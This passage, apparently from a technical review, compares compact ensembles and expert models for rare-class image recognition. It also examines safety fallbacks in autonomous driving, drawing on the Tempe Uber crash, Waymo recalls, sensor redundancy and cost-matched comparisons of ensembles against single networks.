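*NeuroTrails* (2025) combines sharing with sparsity. All members share the same early layers, then the network splits into several heads with their own later layers. Training starts with most of the connections removed, 80% in one version. At regular intervals, it removes the weakest remaining connections and restores the same number elsewhere, choosing those most likely to lower the loss, judging by the gradient. Each head can therefore develop its own pattern of connections.

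In October 2026, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues proposed in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* that the members be created only when an input arrives, by perturbing one trained network. One way is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units on each run. Another is to draw new weights for each run from a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. The system combines the runs into one set of probabilities and may then answer with several classes. For example, it might give "truck" a probability of 0.5, "tree" 0.4 and "car" 0.1. If a correct single answer earns 1 point and a pair containing the correct class earns 0.65, "truck" has an expected score of 0.5 and "truck or tree" has 0.585, so the system gives the pair.

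An ensemble made by perturbing one network has a weakness on rare inputs because all its members come from the same training run. If that run learned to treat branches as a tree, they probably all make that mistake. Wen and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout, which perturbs one network, gave much less varied members than BatchEnsemble or a full ensemble when training data was limited. In their tests, it also improved accuracy over a single network by only 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

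### Fewer weights do not always mean less computation

"Compact" can mean that an ensemble takes little memory or that it takes little computation. Laurent and colleagues measured both for ensembles of four, based on a ResNet-50 and tested on CIFAR-10. They averaged accuracy over five runs:

| Model | Accuracy | Weights (millions) | Multiply-add operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
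| One network | 95.1% | 23.5 | 1.30 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.9% | 23.6 | 5.19 |
| MIMO | 95.4% | 23.6 | 1.30 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 95.9% | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| Four full networks | 96.0% | 94.1 | 5.19 |

A four-member BatchEnsemble has almost the same number of weights as one network, but needs as much arithmetic as four because each member has to process the image. *NeuroTrails* lists BatchEnsemble's computation as 1.10 times that of one network, which is too low for a prediction that uses all four members. Wen and colleagues report that BatchEnsemble runs about three times as fast as four separate networks, because a chip with spare capacity can process the four copies of the image in parallel. A car's computer may not have that capacity. Monte Carlo dropout has the same limitation because it stores one network but must run it once for every member.

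The reported gains vary between studies. Wen and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble raised accuracy from 95.3% to 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.3% to 80.3% on CIFAR-100, where four full networks reached 81.0%. They trained it for 50% longer than the single network. In Laurent and colleagues' tests, BatchEnsemble was more than a point less accurate than a single network when both used a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, and 0.2 points more accurate with a much wider network. Network width may explain some of the disagreement, because Wen and colleagues used a network with four times the usual number of filters and argued that networks with more weights than they need benefit most. But compact ensembles are meant for devices with limited memory and computing power.

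Packed-Ensembles also had a bigger advantage with larger networks, beating a single ResNet-18 by 0.3 points and the two larger networks by 0.8. MIMO showed no such pattern. It tied with the ResNet-18, beat the ResNet-50 by 0.3 points and lost to the widest network by 0.7.

*NeuroTrails* reports the largest savings. On CIFAR-100, three heads reached 83.8% with 0.47 times the computation of one standard network, which scored 79.8%. MIMO scored 82.0%, BatchEnsemble 81.5% and three full networks 83.3%. On ImageNet, NeuroTrails scored 78.1% with 0.67 times the computation, against 76.1% for one network. A design with the same shared trunk and three heads, but no sparsity, also scored 78.1%, at 2.91 times the computation, so on ImageNet sparsity saved computation without adding accuracy. Several of the competing figures come from earlier papers with their own training settings, so differences of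 half a point between methods mean little. The savings also depend on hardware that skips the removed connections, which ordinary chips do not do automatically.

In *SAE*, Ferianc, Fan and Rodrigues (2024) searched automatically through MIMO networks, networks that give answers at several depths, and mixtures of the two. The best design differed between their four image datasets, three of which were medical. The search found designs that were competitive with other methods while reducing computation or the number of weights by up to 1.5 to 3.7 times.

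These results measure average accuracy. The standard CIFAR and ImageNet training sets have similar numbers of images in every class, so the scores don't measure accuracy on rare classes. The closest evidence comes from tests on unusual images. *NeuroTrails* reports that its method was more accurate than a full ensemble at every severity of artificial damage to ImageNet photographs. On black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes, the method beat a single network by 3.0 points and a full ensemble by 0.9. It also beat a single network by 2.0 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so much of the gain on sketches may come from better overall accuracy.

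### Experts for rare classes

Other ensembles are designed for long-tailed data, and their members are called *experts*. An early paper, *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts*, trained separate experts for many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot classes. All three started from a network trained on the whole dataset, so the few-shot expert could use features learned from common classes. Each expert also had a "reject" label for images outside its group of classes, and the system combined the three experts' probabilities.

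The main difficulty was choosing which expert to rely on. When the researchers gave the system the band each test image belonged to, accuracy on medium-shot and few-shot classes rose to about the level of many-shot classes. They concluded that competition between common and rare classes is a worse problem than a shortage of rare images. But supplying the band also makes the task much easier. On ImageNet-LT, labeling an image as few-shot reduces the choice from 1,000 classes to 136, which would raise accuracy even if competition did no harm.

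Wang and colleagues' design, RIDE, trains every expert on all the classes. The experts share the early layers of one network, but each has its own later layers, with a quarter of the usual channels removed to save computation and limit overfitting to rare classes. Each expert has to classify the training images by itself, and an extra term in the loss rewards experts for giving different probabilities. The system averages their scores.

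After each expert runs, a small *router* uses the image features and the highest average scores so far to either accept the answer or call another expert. It learns to call another when the latest expert is wrong and a remaining one is right. In versions with three or four experts, more than half of the many-shot images used only one expert, while over 76% of few-shot images used at least two.

On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest, Wang and colleagues reported:

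| Model | Computation | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 1.0× | 66.1% | 37.3% | 10.6% |
| One network, wider margins for rare classes | 1.0× | 61.5% | 41.7% | 20.2% |
| RIDE, two experts | 0.9× | 67.9% | 48.4% | 21.8% |
| RIDE, four experts | 1.3× | 69.3% | 49.3% | 26.0% |

RIDE's experts trained with the wider-margin loss, so the network in the second row is a fairer baseline than ordinary training, against which RIDE appears to double accuracy on rare classes. Compared with that network, two experts gained 6.4 points on many-shot classes and only 1.6 on few-shot ones, with slightly less computation. They mostly avoided the loss of accuracy on common classes that usually comes with a better objective. Adding more experts helped rare classes more than common ones. In a separate comparison, it raised few-shot accuracy by 16% of its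 starting value and many-shot accuracy by 3.8%.

Results were more favourable with a newer type of network, the Swin transformer. On ImageNet-LT, two Swin experts used slightly less computation than one network trained with the same loss, and they raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.0% on rare (few-shot) classes and from 61.8% to 67.4% on common (many-shot) classes. This is some of the best evidence for the view, since the gain on rare classes is large and came without extra computation or lower accuracy on common classes.

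Part of RIDE's advantage comes from size. On CIFAR-100, four experts without the router used 1.8 times the computation of the single baseline network. When trained only on their averaged answer, they scored 46.3% overall, against 42.0% for the baseline. Wang and colleagues note that experts trained this way do no better than a single network of equal size. Training each expert to do the task individually raised the score to 47.8%, and rewarding disagreement between experts raised it to 48.7%. Adding the router then cut computation to 1.3 times the baseline with almost no loss of accuracy.

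A router also makes the amount of computation depend on the input. In ordinary traffic most images would need only one expert, but a car's computer has to be fast enough for scenes that need all of them, or it will respond most slowly in unusual situations. A router can help only if the first answer looks doubtful. If the first expert confidently labels a truck carrying trees as a tree, the system may not consult the others.

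### Forcing the experts to differ

Later researchers suspected that RIDE's experts were too similar. Zhang and colleagues reported that rewarding the experts for disagreeing did not make them visibly specialise in different classes. In their own design, SADE, one expert learns the long-tailed mix of classes in the training data, another learns an even mix, and a third learns a reversed mix in which the rare classes become common. On ImageNet-LT, SADE had much higher few-shot accuracy than RIDE with the same number of weights.

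In September 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VICAL*, tested whether making experts differ is what produces such gains. They trained sets of three experts on long-tailed CIFAR-100, giving each a different strength of logit adjustment, and gradually widened the differences. To measure similarity they used the Q-statistic, which for a pair of experts is

$$Q = \frac{ab - cd}{ab + cd}$$

where *a* is the number of images both get right, *b* the number both get wrong, *c* the number only the first gets right and *d* the number only the second gets right. If two experts are both right on 60 images and both wrong on 20, and each is right alone on 10, then *Q* is (1,200 − 100)/(1,200 + 100), or 0.85. Independent experts would score about 0.

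Wider differences in logit adjustment lowered *Q* but hardly changed accuracy, and the correlation between *Q* and accuracy was only 0.11. When Zhu and colleagues instead rewarded disagreement directly, much as RIDE does, the correlation was 0.76, so the sets whose experts were most alike were the most accurate. A strong reward for disagreement made each expert much less accurate, and averaging recovered most of that loss but produced no net gain.

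This undermines the assumption that a more varied ensemble must be better, but it does not refute the case for ensembles. Networks that differ because of their random initializations need not lose accuracy, whereas an expert rewarded for disagreeing can earn that reward by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

Zhu and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained for consistency. Their method, VICAL, blends two altered copies of a training image and trains each expert to give the same answer for the blend as a slowly updated copy of itself gives for the originals. It also trains the experts to match the group's average answer on a low-resolution copy. To preserve correct minority answers, the method skips images that an expert gets right and the group gets wrong. Such images made up about 2% of the total, and skipping them raised overall accuracy from 58.6% to 59.1%.

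Their comparison of expert designs on ImageNet-LT includes the number of weights:

| Design | Weights (millions) | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 38.3 | 67.6% | 53.5% | 35.9% | 56.4% |
| SADE | 38.3 | 66.5% | 57.0% | 43.5% | 58.8% |
| BalPoE | 66.1 | 68.2% | 57.2% | 44.9% | 59.8% |
| VICAL | 38.3 | 72.8% | 60.8% | 42.6% | 62.9% |

VICAL has the best overall score, but BalPoE and SADE both beat it on rare (few-shot) classes. BalPoE, another design that gives its experts different logit adjustments, scores highest on those classes but has 1.7 times as many weights. VICAL's training images were randomly altered more strongly than those of the other three, which probably accounts for some of its lead on common classes.

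Some of the improvement comes from the consistency training between copies of an image, not from having several experts. This training also raised the accuracy of a single network on long-tailed CIFAR-100 from 50.6% to 53.6%. VICAL is also hardly compact on that dataset, because its experts keep their full width and share only the first block of layers, which Zhu and colleagues found necessary for high accuracy.

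They attribute VICAL's success to lower variance. On few-shot classes, though, variance fell only from 0.48 to 0.45, while bias fell from 0.65 to 0.59. Making the experts more consistent seems to have improved their typical answer, which helps more on rare inputs than reducing disagreement alone.

In *CLEAR*, an August 2026 design without the limit on compute, Lim (2026) trained 15 separate networks. The first learned from the full long-tailed data, and each later one from a version with a lower cap on the number of images per class. The system gives each network a different weight for each class, based on how often the network is right when it predicts that class. To keep a few lucky guesses from raising a network's weight too much, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so two correct predictions out of two give a score of 3/4 instead of 1.

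CLEAR reached 41.25% accuracy on the few-shot classes of CIFAR-100, against 23.9% for RIDE with three experts, but it uses 15 full networks and so needs roughly 15 times the memory and computation of one. Its many-shot accuracy was slightly lower than RIDE's, at 66.4% against 68.1%. The gain on rare classes also reflects better objectives, since Lim used balanced softmax and further logit adjustment. Rare classes have no images to spare for evaluating the networks, so CLEAR has to evaluate them on their training images, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

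### Averaging weights instead of answers

Merging an ensemble's members after training also reduces the compute needed to run it. *LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) averages the weights of many models into one network, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. This requires every model to start from the same pretrained weights, in this case those of a CLIP image encoder. Averaging the weights of networks with different random starts usually produces a useless network, because the same position in two networks can have different functions.

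LT-Soups trains each model on a subset of the data with a limited imbalance. In the most balanced subset every class has as many images as the rarest one, in the next the largest class can have twice as many, then four times, and so on. The merge goes from the most balanced model to the least, mixing each model into the running average:

$$\bar\theta_n = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_n + \lambda\,\bar\theta_{n-1}$$

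$\theta_n$ is the weights of the *n*-th model, $\bar\theta_{n-1}$ is the running average, which starts from the pretrained weights, and $\lambda$ is 0.3 or 0.7. Finally, the method retrains only the last layer on all the data, to recover information about common classes that the subsets left out.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. One adjusts all the weights of a single model. Another, *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, trains a small number of added weights and leaves the pretrained ones alone. An ordinary "soup" averages models that have all trained on the full long-tailed data. Few-shot accuracy was:

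| Dataset | One model, all weights | Parameter-efficient | Ordinary soup | LT-Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 69.3% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet-LT | 63.9% | 71.5% | 65.5% | 70.7% |
| Places-LT | 41.4% | 50.5% | 43.7% | 50.3% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 75.3% | 81.1% | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 20.0% | 25.5% | 20.0% | 30.9% |

Averaging models trained on the same imbalanced data improved results on rare classes by only 0 to 3.7 points. Averaging models trained on more balanced data helped much more. This fits the bias figures from the 20 networks, because averaging doesn't remove a bias towards common classes that all the members share.

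On rare classes, however, LT-Soups did worse than a single parameter-efficient model on three of the five datasets. Its largest advantage, 5.4 points, was on a chest X-ray dataset with 20 classes, of which at most three can be few-shot, so that result depends on very few diseases. Its main strength is balancing performance across rare and common classes. On iNaturalist, for example, it was 2.9 points worse than the parameter-efficient model on few-shot classes but 4.3 points better on many-shot ones.

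Merging saves computation only after training. On one dataset, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained a final layer and 16 models, which they then merged. The runs can go in parallel and most use much less than the full data, but together they still take far more computation than one training run. This could be worthwhile for a carmaker, which pays for training once but for a computer in every vehicle. However, merging leaves only one network, so disagreement between models can no longer be used to detect unusual inputs.

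### Small specialised networks in driving

Autobrains sells driving software based on this idea. The company describes a system of many small networks, each specialised for particular driving scenarios, and claims that it handles unusual situations better than one large general network. The academic comparisons of RIDE, VICAL and similar designs do not include this system, so they neither support nor contradict the claim.

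The design also differs from most compact ensembles. If one specialist handles a scene, there are no other answers to average, so chance errors from its training remain. The advantage has to come from specialisation, as with the experts for separate bands of classes, and the system has the same difficulty choosing the right specialist. A network for night-time junctions can learn from every night-time junction in the data. But someone has to define the scenarios in advance, and the system may mistake a truck hauling trees down a motorway for an ordinary motorway scene and pass it to a specialist that was never trained on such a truck.

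## The view that rare inputs need independent backups and a safe fallback

More data, a better training objective or a compact ensemble may help a detector find more trucks hauling trees, but none guarantees that it will find them all. Many safety engineers therefore assume the network will miss some and design the rest of the system to handle those misses. The car should have a way to detect trouble, or a second source of evidence that can overrule the network, and it should be able to slow down or stop safely when the evidence is uncertain.

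Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, argues that safety-critical uses need guarantees of accuracy and consistency, which complex learned models do not provide. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems and receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, accepts part of this argument. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) calls more data "necessary, but not sufficient". The company uses an automated tool to look for recurring failures, such as missed small, low obstacles, and then trains against them. It does not try to do this for "black swan" events, combinations of rare conditions that will probably never repeat.

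### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that networks learn very little from dangerous events because those events are so scarce. Each training step changes the weights in a direction averaged over a batch of examples. If almost all the examples are ordinary and contain no information about danger, they mostly add noise to that average.

Suppose that a share $10^{-r}$ of the examples are dangerous. Liu and Feng compare the average over all examples with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero. If the ordinary contributions cancel out in the long run, both averages point in the right direction. If ordinary and dangerous examples also make contributions of similar size, then

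$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge 10^{r}\,\sigma^2_{\text{dangerous}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance, or noise, of each average. For an event that appears in one example in a million, *r* is 6. Keeping the ordinary examples then makes the average at least a million times as noisy, and cancelling that noise would take at least a million times as many examples. Progress makes the problem worse, because a safer car has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from.

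The assumption that contributions are similar in size is most plausible at the start of training, as Liu and Feng acknowledge. Once a network fits the ordinary examples, their contributions shrink, so the real penalty may be much smaller than the formula implies. Liu and Feng's comparison of scale is a stronger argument. They say the imbalance in driving data often exceeds a million to one, whereas existing remedies usually handle less than a thousand to one. ImageNet-LT is also far less imbalanced than driving data, so a method that does well on it may not work for the rarest events on the road.

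Rarity also makes testing harder, since a fleet of self-driving cars may need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate its safety. The most dangerous failures can be rarer than any single error, because misclassifying an object in one video frame is usually harmless, but misclassifying it in several frames in a row can be fatal.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Investigators from the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, used the car's data to reconstruct how its software had classified her:

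| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
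| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along its lane, although the woman was walking across the lanes the whole time.

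The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, so the input was not especially rare on the road.

The car had time to stop when the software first detected her. Under Uber's limits on automatic braking, stopping from 44 mph takes about 41 metres, a distance the car covered in about 2.1 seconds, so a correct prediction within 3.5 seconds of detection would have been early enough. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the software still did not brake hard, because its design allowed hard braking only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

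Averaging several networks might have made the label steadier and so preserved the record of her movement. But if the label had stayed "vehicle", the software would still have expected her to follow the lane.

Neither of the car's two backups worked. Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's path. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic, but they are good evidence that a much simpler backup could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

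The second backup was the driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. A human backup may therefore become less reliable as the system improves.

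After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The company also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact. Keeping the earlier positions and adding a second braking system can help even with objects that the classifier still cannot identify.

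### Robotaxi failures in 2025 and 2026

A *perception error* is a wrong description of the scene, such as a missed truck, while a *planning error* is a bad choice of action despite an adequate description. Better classifiers mainly reduce perception errors, but several recent robotaxi failures involved planning.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. This looks like a planning error, although perception may have contributed if the car could not judge the depth of the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it stopped them from operating when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding.

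In an earlier failure, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too soon. A software update in August 2025 had changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After the update, the system sometimes wrongly inferred that the car was blocking the bus and should move. The cars had detected the buses, so a more accurate object detector would not have solved the problem. Waymo reported no collisions and issued a fix in November 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that NHTSA was investigating whether it had worked, because most of the violations came after the fix.

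Waymo's cars also entered freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, when the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when they drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo attributed the May cases to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

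The seven cars that made the same mistake on one day also show that a large fleet is not a set of independent backups, because cars with the same software tend to share its weaknesses. Waymo updated the software in June, but in November California barred its cars from the state's freeways over a series of construction-zone incidents. Waymo then announced another recall, related to closed freeway lanes, but had not yet finished a remedy. It said no collisions or injuries had occurred in those events.

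### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One safeguard is to let the network *abstain*, or decline to answer, on inputs it may get wrong. The simplest rule is to abstain when the highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. Another is to abstain when an image's features are far from those of the training images. In an ensemble, disagreement between members can also trigger abstention. All of these methods can fail on the inputs that matter most. A network may assign a high probability to "tree" when shown a truck under branches, and if every member of an ensemble makes that mistake, there will be no disagreement to trigger abstention.

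False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and that a car's alarm catches 95% of these scenes but also goes off in 1% of ordinary ones. In 10 million scenes, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,050 for each correct alarm. A stricter threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 ordinary scenes but catch only 60 of the unfamiliar ones. There would still be about 17 false alarms for each correct one, and the alarm would miss 40 unfamiliar scenes instead of 5.

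*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same trade-off in systems that predict danger, where existing methods tend either to be too cautious or to overlook dangerous events.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the response. Slowing slightly for a second does little harm, so a car could do it often. An emergency stop on a freeway can cause a crash, so 1,050 false alarms for each real one would probably be far too many. A system can also wait for an alarm to persist over several frames, which removes many brief errors. But waiting leaves less time to respond, as Uber's one-second delay did in Tempe.

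### Separate sensor channels

Mobileye has proposed a different kind of backup, in which one channel builds a complete model of the car's surroundings from cameras alone and another builds one from radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Uber's system in Tempe also had all three types of sensor, but it combined their data into one classification of each object. A fault in that shared stage could undo the benefit of several sensors. With separate channels, the car can brake for an obstacle that only one of them detects.

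The channels can help with rare inputs because they rely on different physical evidence. A camera system may mistake a truck covered in branches for a tree, but lidar can still detect a large solid object ahead, and radar can measure its speed. The car can then avoid the object without identifying it. Heavy rain or fog can impair cameras and lidar at the same time, so the chance that both channels miss an object can be higher than the product of their separate miss rates, which would be the chance if they failed independently.

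Braking whenever either channel reports an obstacle also combines their false alarms. If each channel raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles, and the alarms do not coincide, the car brakes needlessly twice in that distance. Requiring both channels to agree would remove most of these false alarms, but the car would then miss any obstacle that either channel missed. Separate channels also do little about planning errors. A second channel confirming the floodwater would not have stopped a car whose software allowed it to drive through.

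### Checking a table before the network

In some systems, engineers can find all of a network's errors in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies simplified versions of a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The system's designers had calculated the best advice for a very large number of possible encounters and stored it in a table. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but current aircraft computers have only hundreds of megabytes of memory. A small neural network can reproduce most of the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

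A Safety Net corrects those entries. Engineers run the trained network on every encounter in the original table and save the ones it gets wrong, with their correct answers, in a small lookup table. In flight, the system checks the lookup table first and runs the network only if the encounter is not there. In the version that advises pilots to turn left or right, each of 40 networks covers 53,792 combinations of distance and angles. If a network gets 97% of them right, its lookup table needs about 1,600 entries.

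In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the data right and the lookup tables corrected the rest. The complete system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original tables for turning advice, and more than ten times smaller for advice to climb or descend. This approach suits rare inputs particularly well because the engineers check every encounter in the table, giving rare encounters the same protection as common ones.

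The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real aircraft also meet at distances and angles between those points, where the network could still be wrong. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions between points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time until closest approach. In either version, the system can be only as good as the original table and the aircraft positions it receives.

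The method also requires a finite list of inputs with known correct answers, which a camera cannot provide. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each value, has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions. A carmaker might use a Safety Net for a decision that depends on a few numbers, such as when to brake for an object at a given distance and speed. But the car's perception system would still have to supply those numbers, so the Safety Net would not help if the car failed to detect a truck.

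### When the fallback causes the problem

Frequent stops and requests for help can be dangerous too. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. False alarms may not have caused these collisions, but the collisions show the risk of braking unexpectedly with traffic behind.

A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a weakness in relying on remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the power cut affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to proceed. A company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But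 a surge in requests created a backlog, and delayed responses added to the congestion. Some stopped robotaxis blocked others. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told its cars to pull over and park as the blackout went on.

The requests overwhelmed the staff because one event affected many cars at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request for help once every five hours, and each request takes a minute to handle. Four people could just about handle the work. If a blackout makes every car send ten requests an hour, the company needs about 167 people. A fallback that works well when one car needs help can therefore fail when an unusual event affects the whole fleet.

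Defenders of fallbacks can reply that these are arguments for designing better fallbacks. Waymo said it would update its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively". After the Tempe crash, Uber removed its braking delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. A car can also respond in stages. Waymo's cars, for example, now slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

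This reply is persuasive for hazards that engineers have studied. It is weaker for unfamiliar ones, because the safest response depends on the hazard. Slowing down may be enough near a construction zone, but it did not stop the Waymo car from entering the floodwater. Keeping cars off the road when the risk is high avoids the need to choose a response, but it reduces the service and works only for predictable dangers. Waymo can use weather forecasts to avoid floods, but it cannot predict when a car will encounter a truck hauling trees.

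## Does an ensemble beat one network of the same cost?

Even if a car has backups, its designers must decide how to use the computing power available for perception. An ensemble is usually more accurate than its individual members, but so is a larger single network. Showing that compact ensembles are better therefore requires *cost-matched comparisons*, in which the ensemble and the single network have the same number of weights or need the same amount of computation.

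### What averaging cannot reduce

Suppose that networks predict a number, and that they differ only through independent random choices such as their starting weights. The average squared error of *K* such networks combined is

$$\text{error}_K = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{K}$$

Here, bias is the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many of these networks, and variance is how widely single networks scatter around that average. Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the variance, while making a network larger can reduce both.

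A small network might have a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.08, for a total error of 0.18. Averaging four of them could reduce the variance to 0.02 and the error to 0.12. A single network four times the size might have a squared bias of 0.07 and a variance of 0.04, for a lower error of 0.11. If the extra size reduced the squared bias only to 0.09, the error would be 0.13, and the ensemble would be more accurate. The better choice therefore depends on how much bias a larger network removes, which varies with the task and with how large the network already is.

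For one simple kind of model, a single large model is more accurate than an ensemble with the same total number of features. These models compute fixed random features of the input and learn only how to weight them, with a penalty on large weights. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proves that dividing a fixed number of features among more models raises the error, provided that each arrangement uses its best penalty. The increase is small when every member has more features than there are training examples. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) shows that ensembles of such oversized models quickly become almost equivalent to one model with the same total number of parameters.

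These proofs do not settle the question for real networks, which learn their features as well as the final weights. Ruben and colleagues note that experiments with ensembles of ordinary deep networks have found exceptions to the rule that bigger is better. The condition about the penalty also matters in practice, because an ensemble can beat a badly tuned large network by averaging out some of the error that bad tuning causes. Better tuning might have removed that error without an ensemble.

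### Ensembles and single networks on one line

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, examined whether ensembles handle unusual images better than a good single network. They used 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10, covering 32 designs, and 78 trained on ImageNet, each of a different design. They also trained several copies of some designs, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training images. From these networks they built ensembles of four. Some combined copies of one design, and others combined networks of similar accuracy but usually different designs.

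They compared accuracy on the ordinary test images with accuracy on several shifted test sets. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 contain new photographs collected by the original procedures. CINIC-10 contains ImageNet pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain artificially damaged images.

A straight line relating error on ImageNet to error on ImageNetV2 accounted for 99% of the variation among 93 single networks, and a nearly identical line did the same for 274 ensembles. Under severe artificial damage, the single networks scattered more widely, but the ensembles still overlapped with them. The ensembles had no effective robustness, meaning that they were more accurate than their members on the shifted images only by about as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary images predicted.

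Abe and colleagues then looked at individual images, using the *Brier score*. This is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the right value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. For this score, the benefit of averaging exactly equals the variance of the members' predictions:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} B(f_m) - B(\bar f) = \text{Var}(f)$$

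where $f_m$ is the prediction of member *m* and $\bar f$ is the average. Suppose that an image shows a truck, and that one member gives "truck" 0.9 and "tree" 0.1 while another gives each 0.5. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26. The averaged prediction, 0.7 and 0.3, scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08 is also the variance, 0.04 for each class.

An ensemble of four ResNet-18s had almost the same accuracy as one wider network, both on CIFAR-10 (94.26% and 94.28%) and on the shifted images of CIFAR-10.1 (86.10% and 86.26%). The two also tended to gain on the same images, which is evidence against the idea that disagreement between members reveals something a single network could never learn. Their gains over one ResNet-18, measured image by image, had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some of that correlation is automatic, because almost any better model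 gains a lot on an image that the ResNet-18 got badly wrong. But Abe and colleagues also compared pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks with similar accuracy, and could not distinguish those patterns of gains from this one.

They found little value in disagreement as a warning sign, either. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but they were also less certain individually. Among images with similar levels of individual uncertainty, members usually disagreed about as much on shifted images as on ordinary ones. Monitoring disagreement in a car would therefore have added little to monitoring the individual networks' uncertainty.

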